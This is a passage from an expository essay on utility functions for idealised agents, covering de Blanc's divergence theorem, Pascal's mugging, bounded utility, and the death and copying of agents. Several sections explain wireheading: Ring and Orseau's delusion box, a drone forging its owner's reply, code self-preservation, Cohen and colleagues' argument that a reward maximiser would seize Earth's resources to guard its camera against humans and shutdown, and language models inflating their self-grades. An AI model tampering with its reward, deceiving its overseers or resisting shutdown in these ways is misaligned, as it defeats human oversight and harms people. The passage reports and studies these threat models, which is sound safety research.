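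Letting the utility function depend on actions as well makes less difference. Suppose pressing a red button permanently sets the agent's utility to zero, and otherwise its utility is the first number on the counter. Pressing the button immediately then has expected utility 0, so the theorem no longer holds for every policy. But policies that never press it still have infinite expected utility, and the agent can't rank them against each other.

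De Blanc thought the assumption that utility is a function of perceptions was perhaps the most questionable in his paper, and the first remedy he lists is to drop it. His theorem would then not apply, and whether expected utilities exist would depend on the utility function, though he thought the argument might extend to utility functions with some other domains. He also suggests using an uncomputable utility function, a smaller set of hypotheses, or a bounded utility function.

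### Uncomputable utilities

De Blanc's example of an uncomputable utility function is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This function is unbounded because only finitely many programs have any given length. However, it is not *computably* unbounded, because a short program that could find a sequence with a guaranteed complexity of more than a million bits would itself be a short description of that sequence.

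De Blanc states that the expected utility of any policy is then finite. This is correct for his example prior, at least for computable policies. Environment number $i$ has a program of about $\log_2 i$ bits, so its percepts have complexity at most about $\log_2 i$ plus a constant for the policy. The sum of $2^{-i} \log_2 i$ over all $i$ is finite.

The remedy fails for the usual universal prior, where weights fall much more slowly. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proved that if $K(s)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of a finite string $s$, then

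$$\sum_s K(s)\,2^{-K(s)} = \infty.$$

If a program can approximate a set of weights from below and their sum is finite, they exceed the weights $2^{-K(s)}$ by at most a constant factor. A program can approximate the terms of the sum above from below, but they exceed $2^{-K(s)}$ by the factor $K(s)$, which has no upper limit, so their sum is infinite. For each string $s$, some environment outputs $s$ followed by an end marker and blanks, and describing this environment takes only a constant number of bits more than describing $s$. The expected complexity of the percepts is therefore infinite for an agent with this prior.

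### Fewer hypotheses or a different prior

One reader of the 2007 paper tried to construct a counterexample, which shows how much work the choice of hypotheses does. The utility of an output is the output itself, so $U(n) = n$. The hypotheses are the functions

$$f_i(k) = \bigl(2(1 - 2^{-k})\bigr)^i \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2, 3, \ldots,$$

and $f_i$ has probability $3/4^i$. These probabilities add up to 1. Since $f_i(k)$ is always less than $2^i$, the expected utility of any input is less than

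$$\sum_i \frac{3}{4^i} \times 2^i = 3 \sum_i \frac{1}{2^i} = 3.$$

The utility function is unbounded, yet every expected utility is finite.

Others replied that the theorem requires the hypotheses to include every computable function that fits the results so far. One such function agrees with $f_4$ on all the inputs the agent has tested and returns 1,000 for all others. It fits the data exactly as well as $f_4$, but it isn't on the list. The reader accepted this objection.

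The calculation still fairly illustrates de Blanc's suggestion to use fewer hypotheses. But following that suggestion requires the agent to be certain of things for which it has no evidence. For example, it might have to assign zero probability to the laws of physics failing on one particular day next year. If they did fail that day, ordinary Bayesian updating could never lead the agent to accept that they had.

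One could also keep the hypotheses but lower the probability of those with large payoffs. If utilities are never negative, one can divide the weight $2^{-i}$ of each environment by one plus the highest utility that any policy could get there. Environments with no highest utility would have to be excluded. Each term of the sum is then less than $2^{-i}$, so the sum converges. This prior violates the condition about computable lower bounds, because the penalty for a program depends on how much utility it will deliver, which no algorithm can compute for every program. Some readers therefore regard the condition as the weak point of the theorem. The condition does hold for the standard universal prior, where the length of a program gives a lower bound on its probability.

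### Whether a different domain helps

*Pascal's Mugging* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a related problem that does not involve percepts. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an astronomically large number of people. Because a short program can specify such a number, the probability of the threat shrinks much more slowly than the number of lives grows. Yudkowsky had discussed a variant with de Blanc and others in 2006.

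LessWrong's wiki article, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, says it is unproven that an agent with an unbounded utility function over outcomes must be inconsistent, although people sometimes take either argument to show this.

Kaarel Hänni's draft *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* extends the divergence to utilities over worlds. Hänni assumes that the universe is the output of a program, that some of the program's computations are real events and others only preparation, and that utility is proportional to the number of happy lives. The program first produces all the agent's observations so far, which are hard-coded. It then computes a number $f(m)$ and simulates a long, happy human life $f(m)$ times.

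Hänni chose $f(m) = m \uparrow\uparrow\uparrow m$, in a notation for very fast-growing functions. For $m = 2$ this is only 4, but for $m = 3$ it is a tower of exponents, $3^{3^{3^{\cdots}}}$, with more than seven trillion threes. The program takes $C$ bits plus about $\log_2 m$ for writing down $m$, so its prior weight is about $2^{-C}/m$. The expected number of happy lives includes

$$2^{-C} \sum_m \frac{f(m)}{m},$$

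which diverges. The agent need never perceive any of these lives.

The draft suggests that the assumption about happy lives is also unnecessary, as long as there are universes with provably high utility. A program could search for a proof that some universe has more than a given amount of utility and then create that universe. But Hänni notes that if the program had to simulate universes to evaluate them, it might create a great deal of suffering during the search.

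Changing the domain can therefore avoid the problem only for some utility functions. For example, suppose the value of a world is the number of happy lives in it, capped at the position of the world's program in the list. Under de Blanc's example prior, the expected utility is finite because the sum of $i \times 2^{-i}$ is finite. But few people would say that the value of a life depends on how early the laws of its universe appear in a list of programs. For someone who simply counts lives, de Blanc's first remedy does not work with a universal prior.

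Converting the utility over worlds into one over histories doesn't help either, because the average used in the conversion is infinite or undefined if it includes Hänni's worlds.

The wiki article describes Robin Hanson's reason for penalising such hypotheses. If a world contains $N$ people whose fate depends on one person, only about one in $N$ can be that person. So the probability that you are that person should be lower by a factor of about $N$, which cancels the size of the stakes. But in Hänni's program nobody's decision affects the lives, so the argument doesn't lower that program's probability. Stakes can also be large without a uniquely powerful person, because in a large enough universe a vast number of people could face the same ordinary choice and decide it in the same way for the same reasons.

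### Lotteries without percepts or programs

An impossibility argument from 2022 assumes even less. It mentions no percepts, no programs and no utility function, only preferences between lotteries. Let $A_0$ be some baseline outcome, and suppose there is an endless series of outcomes $A_1, A_2, A_3, \ldots$, each more than twice as good as the one before. More exactly, an even chance of $A_1$ or $A_0$ is better than $A_0$ for certain, an even chance of $A_2$ or $A_0$ is better than $A_1$, and so on. Saving 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on lives would be an example for someone who values every life equally. Now consider the lottery

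$$L = \tfrac12 A_0 + \tfrac14 A_1 + \tfrac18 A_2 + \tfrac1{16} A_3 + \cdots$$

One can also write it as

$$L = \tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac12 A_0 + \tfrac12 A_1\bigr) + \tfrac14\bigl(\tfrac12 A_0 + \tfrac12 A_2\bigr) + \tfrac18\bigl(\tfrac12 A_0 + \tfrac12 A_3\bigr) + \cdots$$

The first bracket is better than $A_0$, the second is better than $A_1$, and so on. If replacing every part of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better, then $L$ is better than the lottery with each bracket replaced by the corresponding $A_i$. But that lottery is $L$, so $L$ would be better than itself.

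If losses as well as gains are unlimited, a contradiction follows from the weaker principle that a mixture of bad lotteries is bad and a mixture of good ones is good. Suppose a lottery saves 1 life with probability 1/2, loses 3 with probability 1/4, saves 9 with probability 1/8, loses 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If we pair the outcomes from the start, the first pair contributes $1/2 - 3/4 = -1/4$ to the expected value, the second contributes $9/8 - 27/16 = -9/16$, and every later pair is also negative. If we instead set the first outcome aside and pair the rest, the first outcome contributes 1/2, the first pair contributes $-3/4 + 9/8 = 3/8$, and every later pair is also positive. By the principle, the lottery is both worse and better than doing nothing.

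One can reject the principles about mixtures, for example by treating all lotteries with infinite expected utility as equally good. Halving the chance of playing $L$ would then not change the gamble's value, which is hard to accept.

Denying that an agent needs preferences over such lotteries seems more promising. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for finitely many outcomes doesn't require them, and unbounded utilities cause no trouble if extreme outcomes are sufficiently unlikely. However, the hypotheses of an agent with a universal prior already include de Blanc's and Hänni's programs, so it faces these lotteries even if no one offers them, and it can avoid them only by changing its prior.

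### Bounded utility

De Blanc thought that a bounded utility function might be the simplest solution. Expected utility is then an average of numbers between two fixed limits, so it exists for every policy, whatever the domain and the prior. The theorem doesn't affect AIXI because AIXI's discounted rewards are bounded.

A drawback of bounded utility functions is that additional good outcomes eventually count for very little. For example, let the utility of $n$ happy lives be $n/(n + 10^{10})$, which is always less than 1. Ten billion lives have a utility of 0.5, and a trillion have about 0.99. An agent with this function would prefer a trillion happy lives for certain to a 98% chance of any larger number.

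## Agents that can alter their own sensors

A bounded utility function guarantees that expected utilities exist, but it doesn't stop an agent from getting a high score by interfering with its own sensors. Suppose a machine values a high number on its population counter. It can run a vaccination campaign, which has a 70% chance of raising the number by a million within a year, or rewire the counter, which has a 99% chance of raising it by a million today. Because its utility function is perception-determined, the machine compares the two plans only by how reliably and how soon they change the display, so it rewires the counter.

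If both plans led to the same percepts with the same probabilities, the machine would be indifferent between them. Cost matters only through its effect on percepts, since a machine that spends money on vaccines has less left for raising the number later. Faking a reading usually takes fewer resources than making a real improvement, which has to change the world and then register on the sensor. A fake can also produce a higher reading, since a rewired counter can show more people than the Earth could feed. AI researchers call this kind of sensor tampering wireheading.

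### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave a formal model of an agent that controls its own inputs. They divided the environment into an inner environment, which is the world in the ordinary sense, and a delusion box that sits between this world and the agent. Each action has two parts, $y_t = (d_t, y^e_t)$. The inner environment responds to $y^e_t$ with a percept $x^e_t$. The box then runs the program $d_t$ on this percept, and the agent receives

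$$x_t = d_t(x^e_t).$$

At first, $d_t$ passes every percept on unchanged. The agent can replace it with any program that turns percepts into percepts, such as one that always outputs a view of the sea. The inner environment can't read the program, so it can't react to the deception.

The agent doesn't initially know that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign a high enough probability to the box's existence for their arguments to hold. An agent with one of the dogmatic priors described earlier might never explore that much.

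The paper considers four variants of AIXI. Each assigns a utility to its history $h$ after every cycle and maximises the expected weighted sum of these utilities. In the table, $M(h)$ is the total prior probability of all environments consistent with $h$, and $m$ is a fixed number of cycles.

| Agent | Utility after cycle $k$ | Weight of cycle $k$, seen from cycle $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward $r_k$, between 0 and 1 | 1 for cycles up to $m$ ahead, then 0 |
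| Goal-seeking | 1 if the percepts so far meet the goal in cycle $k$, otherwise 0 (the goal can be met only once) | $2^{t-k}$ |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted $x_k$ correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 for cycles up to $m$ ahead, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-M(h)$ | 1 for the cycle exactly $m$ ahead, otherwise 0 |

The reward-maximising agent programs the box to replace every reward with 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward the agent expects without using it. In the worst case for the box, trying to use it brings nothing if it doesn't exist, while ignoring it would have brought a reward of 1. The agent still uses the box once

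$$p > p\,\bar r + (1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.5, a probability above 2/3 is enough. The agent can give itself rewards and leave the rest of each percept unchanged, so it still observes the world.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box whenever doing so is faster than reaching the goal. Suppose a traveller's goal is to see the sea, which is ten cycles away, and three cycles of suitable percepts would count as seeing it. The real journey is worth $2^{-10}$ and the box is worth $p \times 2^{-3}$, so she prefers the box once $p$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%.

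The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to output something predictable. Ring and Orseau's argument relies on the fact that each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight of environments, so an agent makes about $-\log_2$ of an environment's prior probability in errors before learning it. If the true environment has a prior probability of $2^{-1000}$, and all environments with a box together have $2^{-20}$, the agent should become convinced that a box exists after about 20 errors, long before the 1,000 it might need to learn everything else. It can then avoid all further errors by programming the box. The step from one environment to a class is informal, because environments with boxes can disagree about the next percept, and errors may also eliminate many of them.

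The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out environments. Because the agent programs the box, it can predict the box's output and learns little from it once it knows that the box exists. Percepts from the box can't reduce $M(h)$ below the total weight of all environments with a box, whereas percepts from the inner environment can reduce it towards the weight of the one true environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal agent of this kind, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment, will not use the box consistently. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly, but don't prove it.

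Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. Their arguments about the reward-maximising and goal-seeking agents rely on short inequalities and are close to proofs, given the assumption about what the agent already believes. Their arguments about the other two agents are less rigorous.

The prediction-seeker uses its whole history to predict the next percept, so its utility function depends on its actions as well as its percepts. A history-based utility function is therefore not enough to make an agent reject the box. An agent whose utility function was converted from one over worlds can reject it, because that function uses the record of actions to discount altered percepts.

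Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for a general artificial intelligence, since it remains interested in the real world. Such an agent could still do harm, because it would have a reason to flood a village if it could learn a lot from watching the flood.

Ring and Orseau also consider what happens if the environment can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the environment can replace the code only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to deliver a reward of 0. The optimal reward-maximising agent then receives 1 whenever its code is intact and 0 otherwise, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a dilemma, because to benefit from the box they must replace the percepts that would warn them of danger. Ring and Orseau suggest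 that the goal-seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

### Utility functions of the observed history

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed replacing reward with a utility function that the agent applies to its complete history of actions and percepts. A reward maximiser sums numbers it receives from outside, so whoever controls that channel controls its utility. Dewey's observation-utility maximiser instead computes utility with a function it already has, which need not give weight to any incoming number. For example, its designer could assign a utility of zero to every history in which the agent reprograms a delusion box, however high the readings are.

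The designer still has to anticipate sensor tampering. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker also applies a fixed function to what it has observed, and it uses the delusion box to alter its observations. The forum post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* makes a similar objection to another proposal for replacing rewards with a utility function of the history: the function's input is still limited to what the agent can observe. An agent can get around this by using its record of actions to estimate hidden facts, but the designer then has to specify which hidden facts matter, and can't list every way of tampering with a camera, a wire or a witness.

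Dewey's main proposal is for agents that are uncertain which utility function is right and learn about it from experience. Such a value learner chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h),$$

where $h$ runs over complete histories that begin with the history so far, and $P(h \mid a)$ takes account of the agent's later choices. The designer no longer needs to write down the right function, but does need to provide candidates and a rule for $P(U \mid h)$, the probability that $U$ is right given everything the agent has done and seen.

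As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, this formula evaluates each future with the probabilities that the agent would give to the utility functions in that future. The post uses the example of a drone that brings you a sandwich at home or at work. Suppose you are equally likely to want either. The drone always reaches your home but reaches your workplace only 60% of the time. If it asks you and follows your answer, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. It could also forge a reply from you that says "home". If its rule treats every such reply as genuine, forging one gives an expected utility of 1, so the drone forges it. If its rule takes the forgery into account, the odds stay even and flying to your home is worth only 0.5, so the drone does better to ask.

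The learning rule must not reward the agent for producing evidence in favor of a utility function that is easy to satisfy. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some types of agent have an incentive to influence what they learn, and described an "indifferent" agent that has no such incentive. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* points out that when an agent acts on what it has learned while still learning from a person, that person's feedback becomes something the agent can optimize. Even a small change in the environment can make a learning process open to manipulation.

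A commenter on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* noticed that Dewey's paper contained no theorems. The commenter found Dewey's choice of utility functions even more puzzling because Dewey's adviser was de Blanc, and wondered whether Dewey really thought they were a good idea and whether de Blanc now agreed. Someone replied that Dewey had once talked about a "hidden reward tape", which apparently hadn't made it into the paper.

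The formula resolves part of the puzzle. Dewey's functions take actions as well as percepts, so they are history-based. Uncertainty about the right function can also represent uncertainty about the world. Suppose a tape that the agent never sees lists the true rewards. We can treat each possible tape as a candidate utility function. Averaging over the candidates given the history is the same calculation as converting a utility function over worlds into one over histories. This works only if the agent's hypotheses include such tapes and its learning rule connects them correctly to its evidence.

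Curt Welch raised another objection, about hardware, in a newsgroup thread that Tyler (2011) opened on Dewey's *Learning What to Value*. Welch argued that Dewey's agents would be reward maximisers after all. Any real agent of this kind needs hardware that calculates expected values, and Welch saw such an agent as two machines, one that does this calculation and another that picks actions to maximise the result. Since the hardware is part of the world, a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that it could modify that hardware.

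Tyler thought it made some difference whether the part that assigns values belongs to the agent. If it does, a designer can build in the goal directly, while an agent that receives rewards from outside has to infer the goal from them. He didn't accept that all such systems would wirehead, but thought agents like Dewey's probably would unless their designers took special care.

### Maximising utility and maximising its calculation

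Welch's objection assumes that the second machine picks actions to maximise what the first will calculate later. JGWeissman had distinguished this from maximising expected utility a year earlier, with the agent that chooses a false belief because it expects to calculate a higher number afterwards. Let $C_a$ be the number that the agent's procedure will return after action $a$. The two rules are

$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } E[C_a] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } E[U \mid a].$$

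The two rules usually recommend the same action. If the agent will remember its whole history and update its beliefs correctly, its later estimates of $U$ may be higher or lower than its present estimate, but their average equals the present estimate, as with the two possible reports after the ordinary medicine. JGWeissman notes that a designer might expect the first rule to work because the agent was built to have accurate beliefs.

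The two rules give different results when an action would damage the later calculation. The action might erase the agent's memory, give it a false belief that it can't correct, or change the procedure itself. JGWeissman mentions the last case, in which the agent modifies the procedure so that it returns high values for states of the universe that would have occurred anyway. An agent following the first rule would rate this plan highly, while one following the second would evaluate it with its current procedure and find that the modification improves nothing.

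An agent with a utility function over worlds might therefore resist the delusion box even if it followed the first rule. If it remembers programming the box to show a healthy village, it will not later take the picture as evidence that the village is healthy. To deceive itself, it would also have to forget programming the box or damage its ability to reason about having done so.

This distinction answers Welch's claim that every machine that calculates values must be a reward maximiser. The hardware can calculate the value of possible futures without using its own later output as the measure of that value. But a designer has to build the machine to follow the second rule, and the hardware must keep following it. Welch suggested that in some designs the calculation might be so entangled with the rest of the machine that the agent couldn't alter it without breaking itself.

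### The magic box and the camera

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent already believed in the delusion box. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced reward maximiser would learn by experiment that it could control its own reward.

Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The display is always right, so the designers don't have to work out how to measure goodness. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number from the image and sends it to the agent as its reward.

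Two models explain all past rewards equally well. In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, while in the proximal model it is the number the camera records. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so the distal model is false. From then on, the agent tries to make sure the camera always records a 1. In a similar example from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an agent that gets rewards when its camera detects a smile glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

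The argument needs several assumptions. Cohen lists the first five in the interview, and he and Hutter state the last in an article on The Decoder, a news site:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
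- Experiments to distinguish the models are cheap.
- It is possible for the agent to gain enough power to secure its reward.
- A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a direct contest.

Cohen illustrates the assumption about planning with an agent that shouldn't bother to experiment, because it considers one model a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. But suppose an agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, has a million cycles ahead, and could raise its reward from 0.5 to 1 per cycle if that model is true. The information is worth about 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 units of reward, while spoiling one cycle to get it loses at most 1.

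An agent that controls a camera can always do more to protect it. Cohen says that if an agent could reduce the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it would do so. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would seek all usable energy on Earth to defend the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, leaving people none to live on. An interviewer objected that the agent could more easily edit its own memory than take over the world. Cohen replied that this wouldn't be enough, because the agent would expect people to shut it down the next day.

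Some agents clearly don't meet the assumptions. For a chess program, the model "I get a reward when I win" is far simpler than one that includes a planet, a computer and a simulated game, and moving pawns is a poor way to test which model is right. Cohen thinks the proximal model becomes plausible for agents that already need to understand cameras and computers to do their work. He has also designed an agent to violate the assumption about rational planning. The interview discusses other possible ways to avoid the problem, including short-sighted agents, risk-averse agents and agents that imitate people.

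An interviewer suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen answered that designers would need a way to signal this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly more complicated proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. He thought it might be worth studying whether many such complications could make the proximal model too implausible for the agent to consider.

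A more basic objection is that the experiment shows only where rewards come from, not what is worth achieving. The doctor treating anaemia remotely also knew how to get perfect laboratory reports, but she still prescribed the cure. The experiment would lead an agent to guard the camera only if its utility function were the sum of the rewards it receives. AIXI's utility function is that sum by definition, but it isn't obvious that the same is true of a system whose developers trained it with rewards.

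### Systems trained by reward

A training algorithm changes a system so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. This doesn't by itself give the system a utility function, over the reward signal or anything else. If a robot never covers its camera during training, no reward reinforces covering it, and the robot may learn to tidy rooms without representing rewards. The argument about the camera applies more directly to a system that predicts its future rewards and searches for the plan with the highest total. Training can also reinforce tampering if the system happens to try it and gets a high reward.

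Experiments confirm that training can have this effect. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), small agents learned to wirehead in both tasks, even though their reward signal, modelled on satiation, had a provable cap on its total. Giving them a signal that they could refill themselves led to worse results than giving them none, but a modest penalty for refilling it was enough to restore the intended behavior. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines language models that evaluate their own work, which could in principle raise their reward by giving themselves better grades. It distinguishes such tampering with the measurement from other forms of reward hacking, such as that of a robotic gripper that learned to move between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding it. It concludes that wireheading calls for designs in which agents can't gain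 control of their reward signals. A system that inflates its grades might be pursuing reward, or it might only have acquired a habit that training reinforced. To tell which, researchers would have to see what it does when inflating its grades no longer brings a reward.

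## Death, copies and selfish preferences

The definition of a perception-determined utility function assumes that an agent receives a single, endless sequence of percepts. But agents can die or be switched off, and a program could be copied so that two machines share a past but then receive different percepts. In both cases, the utility function needs a further rule to assign a value.

### When percepts stop

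De Blanc's prior leaves out programs that stop producing percepts, but AIXI's prior has to include them, so some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite history.

Suppose an agent's hypotheses together give a probability of 0.6 that the lamp will be green in the next cycle and 0.3 that it will be red. The missing 0.1 belongs to programs that produce no further percept. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that can fall short of 1 in this way, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and a next action $y$, it is

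$$L_\nu(h,y) = 1 - \sum_x \nu(x \mid h,y).$$

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this number as the probability that the agent dies in the next cycle. They use "death" to mean only that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. The actions stop when the percepts do, because a policy needs the latest percept to choose the next action.

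On this reading, finite histories also need utilities, which can't be derived from those of infinite histories. The machine with the lamp assigned 1 to endless green and 0.6 to endless dark. Ten green cycles followed by nothing might have utility 1, because the machine saw only green, or 0, because the green wasn't endless. If a button produces ten green cycles and then destroys the machine, the machine prefers pressing it to endless dark if the utility is 1, but not if it is 0.

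When utility is a sum of rewards, it can be calculated by adding up what the agent received before its end. Martin and colleagues show that an agent maximising this sum acts as if it would receive a reward of 0 in every cycle after its end, even if nobody specified that value in its design. They replace an environment that may stop with one that instead enters a state where it repeats a special percept, with a reward of 0, forever. The probability of entering this state equals the semimeasure loss. Every policy has the same value in both environments because the added percepts contribute only zeros to the sum.

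A reward of 0 forever is the worst possible future if the other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that is certain to end its history immediately, provided another action has positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

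This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference. For an agent that lives forever, with discount weights that sum to 1, adding $c$ to each reward raises the value of every policy by $c$. If the agent receives only $T$ rewards before its history ends, the value rises by

$$c \times E\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t\right].$$

The expectation is larger for policies under which the agent tends to survive longer, so raising all rewards favors survival and lowering them favors an early end.

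Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An AI with such rewards would have an incentive to end itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that this agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself would be a significant design challenge.

### Three readings of the missing probability

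Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the agent has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action ends the history with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

Always taking the safe action has a value of 1. An agent that always takes the risky action receives its reward in cycle $t$ only if it has survived $t$ risks, which has probability $2^{-t}$. The value is therefore

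$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\times 2^{-t}\times 2 = \frac23,$$

so the agent prefers the safe action. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, the safe policy is worth 0 and the risky one 1/3, so the preference reverses. Positive rewards don't guarantee caution either. With the original safe reward of 1 and a risky reward of 4, the risky policy would be worth 4/3, and the agent would accept an even chance of ending in every cycle.

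Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss coincides with a chance of death. A program that stops producing percepts may just be a defective predictor, like a weather model that crashes while calculating a forecast, so its stopping need not mean that the agent dies.

If the missing probability instead reflects ignorance, it could belong to any continuation of the history, so the agent has to consider every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility across these distributions. They calculate this with a Choquet integral, which extends expectation to probabilities that aren't additive.

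In the example, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation gives 1 in every cycle. The risky policy then gives 2 in cycle $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$ and 1 otherwise, which makes its value

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\,(1+2^{-t}) = \frac43.$$

A third method, Solomonoff normalisation, ignores the hypotheses that have stopped and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. It treats the risky policy as giving 2 in every cycle.

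| Treatment of the missing probability | Always risky | Always safe |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's end, with no further reward | 2/3 | 1 |
| An unknown continuation, assumed to be the worst | 4/3 | 1 |
| Ignored, with the rest scaled up | 2 | 1 |

If 0 is the lowest possible reward, treating the loss as death gives the same values as assuming the worst continuation, since both assign a reward of 0 to every later step. The two differ when rewards can be negative. Under the worst-case assumption, an agent whose rewards lie between −1 and 0 would expect −1 forever after a program stops, so it would have no reason to seek that outcome. Adding a constant to every reward shifts all worst-case values equally, so it doesn't change the agent's choices.

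That is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the worst case is the right one to consider. Wyeth and Hutter accept that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and suggest that one might instead look for a philosophically justified normalisation.

### What an agent learns by surviving

If the loss represents a real risk of death, the agent has trouble estimating it. Suppose one hypothesis gives the agent a 10% chance of dying in each cycle, while another predicts the same percepts with no such risk. Each cycle the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis against the safe one by 0.9. If the odds were even at first, they are about 1 to 200 after 50 cycles.

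This is correct Bayesian updating, since only about one in 200 agents exposed to the risk would survive that long. But an agent that does will believe it is almost certainly safe, even if its next cycle is as dangerous as the first. Only the agent's own death could favor the risky hypothesis, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in the next cycle shrinks to zero as it survives, whatever the true risk.

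The result applies only to the actions the agent takes, so AIXI learns, in the paper's words, "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". Suppose one action is always safe and another is like jumping off a cliff. An agent that always takes the safe action never finds out whether it could survive the other, so it may go on believing that the other would kill it.

### Leaving out the futures without oneself

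A perception-determined utility function gives the same value to any two worlds that differ only after the agent's percepts have stopped. An agent with this utility function therefore can't care about what happens after its death. It may still care about the risk of dying, even though it would perceive nothing after death.

A related idea comes up in debates about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits into branches with different outcomes. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* distinguishes two camps. "Immortalists", such as Max Tegmark, think people should always expect to experience survival, because they can only be in a branch where they are alive. "Mortalists", such as Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace, think the interpretation doesn't imply this, and that our situation is like that of someone in a single world governed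 by chance.

Even the immortalist view is about what people should expect to experience, not which futures matter. To draw a conclusion about which futures matter, we would also have to assume that "only worlds you are around to experience count". *Quantum suicide what worlds count*, the source of that wording, rejects the assumption even if the many-worlds interpretation is true.

We can state the assumption without any physics. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent continues to exist, $v$ its average utility if it does, and $d$ the utility of a history that ends now. Its expected utility is

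$$p\,v + (1-p)\,d.$$

An agent that ignores futures in which it doesn't exist uses $v$ alone. If $v$ is 10, $d$ is 0 and $p$ is 1/2, the correct value is 5, but this agent calculates 10. The two values agree for every $p$ only if $d$ equals $v$, so ignoring the ending amounts to treating it as being as good as an average continued life. No utility function can do this for all options, because if two options with $v = 10$ and $v = 20$ could both end after the same history, that history would need two different utilities.

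Ignoring these futures also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which requires that an agent's preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with a third in the same proportion. Suppose option A gives a 10% chance of a future worth 10 and a 90% chance of no future, while option B gives a future worth 9 for certain. An agent that ignores the 90% values A at 10 and prefers it to B. If each option is then mixed equally with a future worth 0, the mixture with A has a 5% chance of 10, a 50% chance of 0 and a 45% chance of no future, so the agent values it at 0.5/0.55, or about 0.9. The mixture with B is worth 4.5, so the agent now prefers that one.

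The procedure in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* ideally averages over all possible futures, so those in which the person dies early keep their full weight. If utility is pleasure minus pain, someone who expects more pleasure than pain in the rest of their life has a strong reason to avoid an early death.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

Copying raises a different problem, because it makes "the agent's percepts" ambiguous. Wei Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, considered cases of this kind while asking how an agent could come to care more about itself than about others. He listed three possible designs:

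- An agent with a perception-determined utility function, like AIXI.
- An agent with a fixed world-determined utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent.
- An agent with a world-determined utility function that changes. It cares about everyone at first, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

A case from the comments under the post shows how these designs can differ. You are about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other.

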